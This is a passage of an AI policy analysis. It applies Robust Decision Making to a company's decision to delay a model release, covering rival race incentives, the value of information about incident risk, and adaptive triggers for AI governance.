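*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses RDM to support an argument, without running a model. It contrasts RDM with planning from a forecast in one paragraph, then argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and include too little about what to do when prevention fails. Its main proposal is a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for scenarios chosen by an independent panel.

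Other writers recommend robust policies without using this procedure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls for regulation that holds up across several possible AI futures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. An RDM study could test such recommendations by looking for futures in which they do badly.

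### Scenarios that people write in advance

RAND has run exercises on AI crises under the name "Day After AGI". Girven, writing about the project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with each run lasting about two hours. Participants discuss what the government should do in the scenario they are given. As in RDM, the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, but the organisers write the scenarios instead of finding them by searching a set of simulated futures.

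In one scenario, American officials learn that China has begun a $200bn programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that participants' advice over six runs depended on how large and lasting they thought the advantage of being first would be, and how much time they thought was left to act. In another scenario, AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that participants in four runs favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

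The exercises therefore identified uncertainties that could change a decision, which makes them a good source of inputs for an RDM study. But a few discussions of one story cannot show how large the first-mover advantage would have to be to change the best response, or which other conditions would also have to hold.

Language models can now produce far more stories. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes using generative AI to rewrite and evaluate policy scenarios at a scale that would otherwise be too expensive. But PRIM needs a table with a value for every input in every future, so someone would still have to turn each story into numbers before searching for patterns.

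### A design for a pause study

The design below extends the delay example into a small RDM study. Nobody has run the study, so it has no findings. The ranges for p and C are the same as before, and the others are round numbers for illustration.

The company chooses among four actions:

- release now
- wait three months
- wait six months
- plan to wait six months, but release immediately if a rival releases a similar model

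| Uncertain input | Range |
|---|---|
| p, probability of a severe incident after immediate release | 0.5% to 5% |
| r, share of that probability removed by six months of safety work | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Share of that benefit gained in the first three months | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| H, harm from an incident | $10bn to $500bn |
| C, benefits forgone over six months | $0.27bn to $0.33bn |
| g, the rival's incentive to race | 0.2 to 5 |
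| Month in which a racing rival releases its model | 1 to 12 |
| m, share of the risk reduction that this release cancels | 0.3 to 1 |

The expected cost of an action is

p · H · [1 − k · (1 − ℓ)] + benefits forgone

where k is the share of the risk removed by the time the company releases. In the original example, the analyst set ℓ, the share of the reduction lost to rivals, directly. Here it depends on the rival's behaviour. It equals m if the rival releases during the wait and zero otherwise.

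The study would also record the probability of a severe incident from any company's model, so that readers who reject the dollar value of H can still compare the actions. For the six-month wait, a case of interest is a future in which waiting has a regret of more than $0.1bn relative to the best of the four actions. The analyst would repeat the search with other regret limits.

A laptop could simulate 10,000 futures with this model in seconds. The analyst could search half of them with a tuned version of PRIM and use the other half to score the boxes. The result would be a statement of this form, with numbers that only a run of the model could supply: "Waiting six months fails in b% of the sampled futures in which p is below p₁ and g is above g₁, and these futures contain a% of all its failures." The company would publish such a statement for each action, with the input ranges beside it.

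### How the rival responds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, provide a simple rule for the rival. In their game, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x of being first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. When the other country is holding back, a country gains by accelerating if

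(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c

Dividing the left side by c gives g, the rival's incentive to race. The rival races when g is above 1. Suppose x is 0.3 and being first is worth $100bn more than being second. Accelerating is then worth $20bn before counting the danger. If the rival puts the cost of the danger at $10bn, g is 2 and the rival races. At $30bn, g is 0.67 and the rival holds back. The analyst can sample g directly instead of four quantities that nobody can measure well.

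The rule assumes that the rival can see the pause. In the same game, a country that expects the other to accelerate does better by accelerating too, however large c is, because both will bear that cost anyway. A rival that suspects the company of continuing in secret would therefore race at any value of g. The study should include a switch between a rival that follows the rule and one that always races. If the six-month wait fails mainly in futures where the rival always races, the company should look for ways to let outsiders verify its pause.

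The timing of AGI also matters in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, in which countries earn something each round until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating would bring a net gain of $10bn if AGI arrived this round, but holding back would earn $2bn more if it did not. When both countries commit to one strategy, holding back is stable only if the chance of arrival in each round is below about 17%. With these invented figures, restraint would break down as AGI came closer, which is when it would be most useful.

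Other models give the rival different motives. In the one-round game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects the usual description of the race. The analyst could add each plausible rule for the rival to the switch and check whether the box for the six-month wait stays roughly the same.

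### Objections and replies

RAND's water study started from a simulation of a real supply system, but AI policy has no comparable simulation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that no model with validated parameters links technical capability to its effects on society. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach certain levels, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

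Defenders of RDM can reply that an exploratory model does not have to predict. A company that decides without one still makes assumptions about its rivals and its safety work, but doesn't write them down. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and working out solutions with the people affected. Using several models helps if their results differ, because the differences show where to look for evidence. If the models all leave out the same thing, similar results mean little. The study above could therefore help a company question its plan but could not show that the plan is safe.

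A rival can also read the company's study and act on it, whereas the climate will not change because a water agency publishes its plan. If the company announces that it will release as soon as a rival does, a rival that benefits from the pause has a reason to hide its own model for as long as possible. Sampling the rival's release date at random would miss this, so the analyst can instead have the simulated rival choose the date that suits it best in each future, given the company's plan. This covers only the strategies someone has thought to include, so it is worth asking people who play the rival in exercises to find others.

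Extreme outcomes are harder to deal with because an analyst could make delay look safer just by allowing for a larger catastrophe. With r at 0.4 and no loss to rivals, the six-month wait beats immediate release at every p in the range once H exceeds $150bn. If the analyst samples H evenly on a logarithmic scale, 31% of futures are above that level when the upper limit is $500bn, and 71% are when it is $100 trillion. In the forum discussion *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a defender of these methods concedes that choosing extreme futures can be arbitrary and that concentrating on wildly unrealistic ones would be counterproductive, but replies that researchers have developed ways to select scenarios.

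It is better to report the boundary as well as the percentage. "Delay can be wrong only if H is below $150bn" is true in both samples, and readers can debate the $150bn figure directly. Human extinction should have its own measure, such as its probability under each action, because any dollar value large enough to represent it would outweigh everything else.

The same answer works for ranges based on judgement, provided they are wide enough to contain the boundary. Each party can supply a range, and the study can use the widest combination. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI, so one expert's range is unlikely to be wide enough.

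### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the company learns that its plan fails when p is low. Before changing the plan, it should ask how much it would pay to know p. The upper limit is p's information value, formally called the expected value of perfect information:

value of knowing p = E[max(D, 0)] − max(E[D], 0)

Here E means the average over the possible values of p. Suppose p is either 0.5% or 3.5%, with equal probability, and the other inputs are at baseline. D is then −$0.2bn or +$0.4bn, an average of +$0.1bn, so without further information the company delays. If it could learn p first, it would release at 0.5% and delay at 3.5%, for an average gain of $0.2bn. Knowing p is worth the difference between the two averages, $0.1bn.

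With everything else at baseline, the company should pay nothing to learn C, because no value in its range would change the choice. The value of learning C can change as the company learns other facts. If it discovered that p was exactly 1.5%, delay and release would be tied at the central estimate of C. Learning C would be worth about $7.5m in that case if all values in its range were equally likely.

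Advisers who disagree about the probabilities can still find out how far the answer depends on them:

| Probability that p is 0.5% and not 3.5% | Best choice without more information | Value of knowing p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Delay | $20m |
| 50% | Delay | $100m |
| 67% | Tie | $133m |
| 90% | Release | $40m |
| 95% | Release | $20m |

Advisers whose probabilities range from 10% to 95% disagree about whether to delay, but they can all agree that settling the question is worth at least $20m.

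Real research is less reliable. If a study identified the true value of p 80% of the time, whichever value it was, the information would be worth $40m at equal odds. If the study were right two-thirds of the time or less, the information would be worth nothing, because the company would delay regardless of the result. A cheap but unreliable evaluation can therefore be useless for this decision even if it shifts people's estimates of p.

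### Adaptive plans

Some conditions become clear only after a plan has started. An adaptive plan names an observation to watch, called a signpost, and an action the company has prepared. The company takes that action if the signpost reaches a set value, called the trigger. In the water study, the signpost was the agency's supply reserves, and the prepared action was to invest in more supply.

Suppose the company starts the six-month delay and learns the true value of p after three months. As in the earlier version of the example, the first three months remove 24% of the risk and cost $0.15bn. If p is 0.5%, the company releases at three months and is $0.09bn worse off than if it had released immediately. If p is 3.5%, it waits the full six months and is $0.4bn better off than if it had released immediately.

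| When the company learns p | Expected gain over immediate release | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | $200m | $100m |
| After three months | $155m | $55m |
| After six months | $100m | None |

By month three, the company has already paid for half the delay and received more than half the safety benefit. The second half costs $0.15bn and removes another 16% of the risk, so continuing is worthwhile only if p is above about 1.9%. The trigger for stopping early is therefore higher than the original break-even value of 1.5%. A company that estimates p at 1.7% would be right to choose six months over immediate release at the start, if those were its only options, and also right to stop at month three. Analysts should therefore calculate a trigger for the date when someone will use it.

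The chance to wait and learn is usually a reason to delay. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts waiting when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan explains this by modelling the race as a contest to move first. In the delay example, a rival's release during the first three months could make the information about p useless before it arrived.

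Adaptive plans for AI systems can also work on a smaller scale. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an organisation that decides how much authority to give an AI system whose reliability it can judge only from evidence. The policy it tests reduces the AI's authority when the evidence worsens and can restore it when the evidence improves. The researchers knew the AI's true condition in the simulation, so the result shows that such a rule can work, but not that organisations will have good enough evidence to use it.

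### Choosing signposts for AI

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such indicators as automatic triggers. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Appropriate responses also depend on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

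This is a good argument against triggers that consist only of a capability milestone. Passing an examination does not by itself change which policy is best, so it is unsurprising that governments did not respond. A trigger from an RDM study would at least come with a reason, because the study would have found that another action does better once the trigger is reached. One candidate is Gan's minimum productivity of safety research, below which no policy could keep both of the promises he studied, but someone would first have to measure that productivity.

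A signpost also has to give enough warning. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months and a government needs six months to put a response in place. In that time the indicator will grow to 2.8 times its value at the trigger, so the trigger has to be about 35% of the level at which the response must be working. If the indicator doubles every two months, the trigger has to be 12.5% of that level. A government that had set its trigger for the slower rate would have its response in place three months late.

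Earlier triggers cause more false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. How early to set a trigger should depend partly on how disruptive the prepared action is. A company can tolerate many more false alarms from a trigger that only starts an extra round of tests than from one that stops a release, so it could use an early trigger for the tests and a later one for stopping the release.

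Different policies should also respond to different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond when an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability, before its release, while help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement. They add that governments need years to build retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance, so this preparation has to start before those signs appear.

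The most obvious signpost for the delaying company is a rival's public release, but by then the delay has already lost part of its benefit. Earlier signs, such as internal test results, are easier to hide. Mengesha's registry could help because rivals would have to state in advance what they would do if another company paused. Companies might file plans they had no intention or ability to carry out, so Mengesha proposes regular drills and financial bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.
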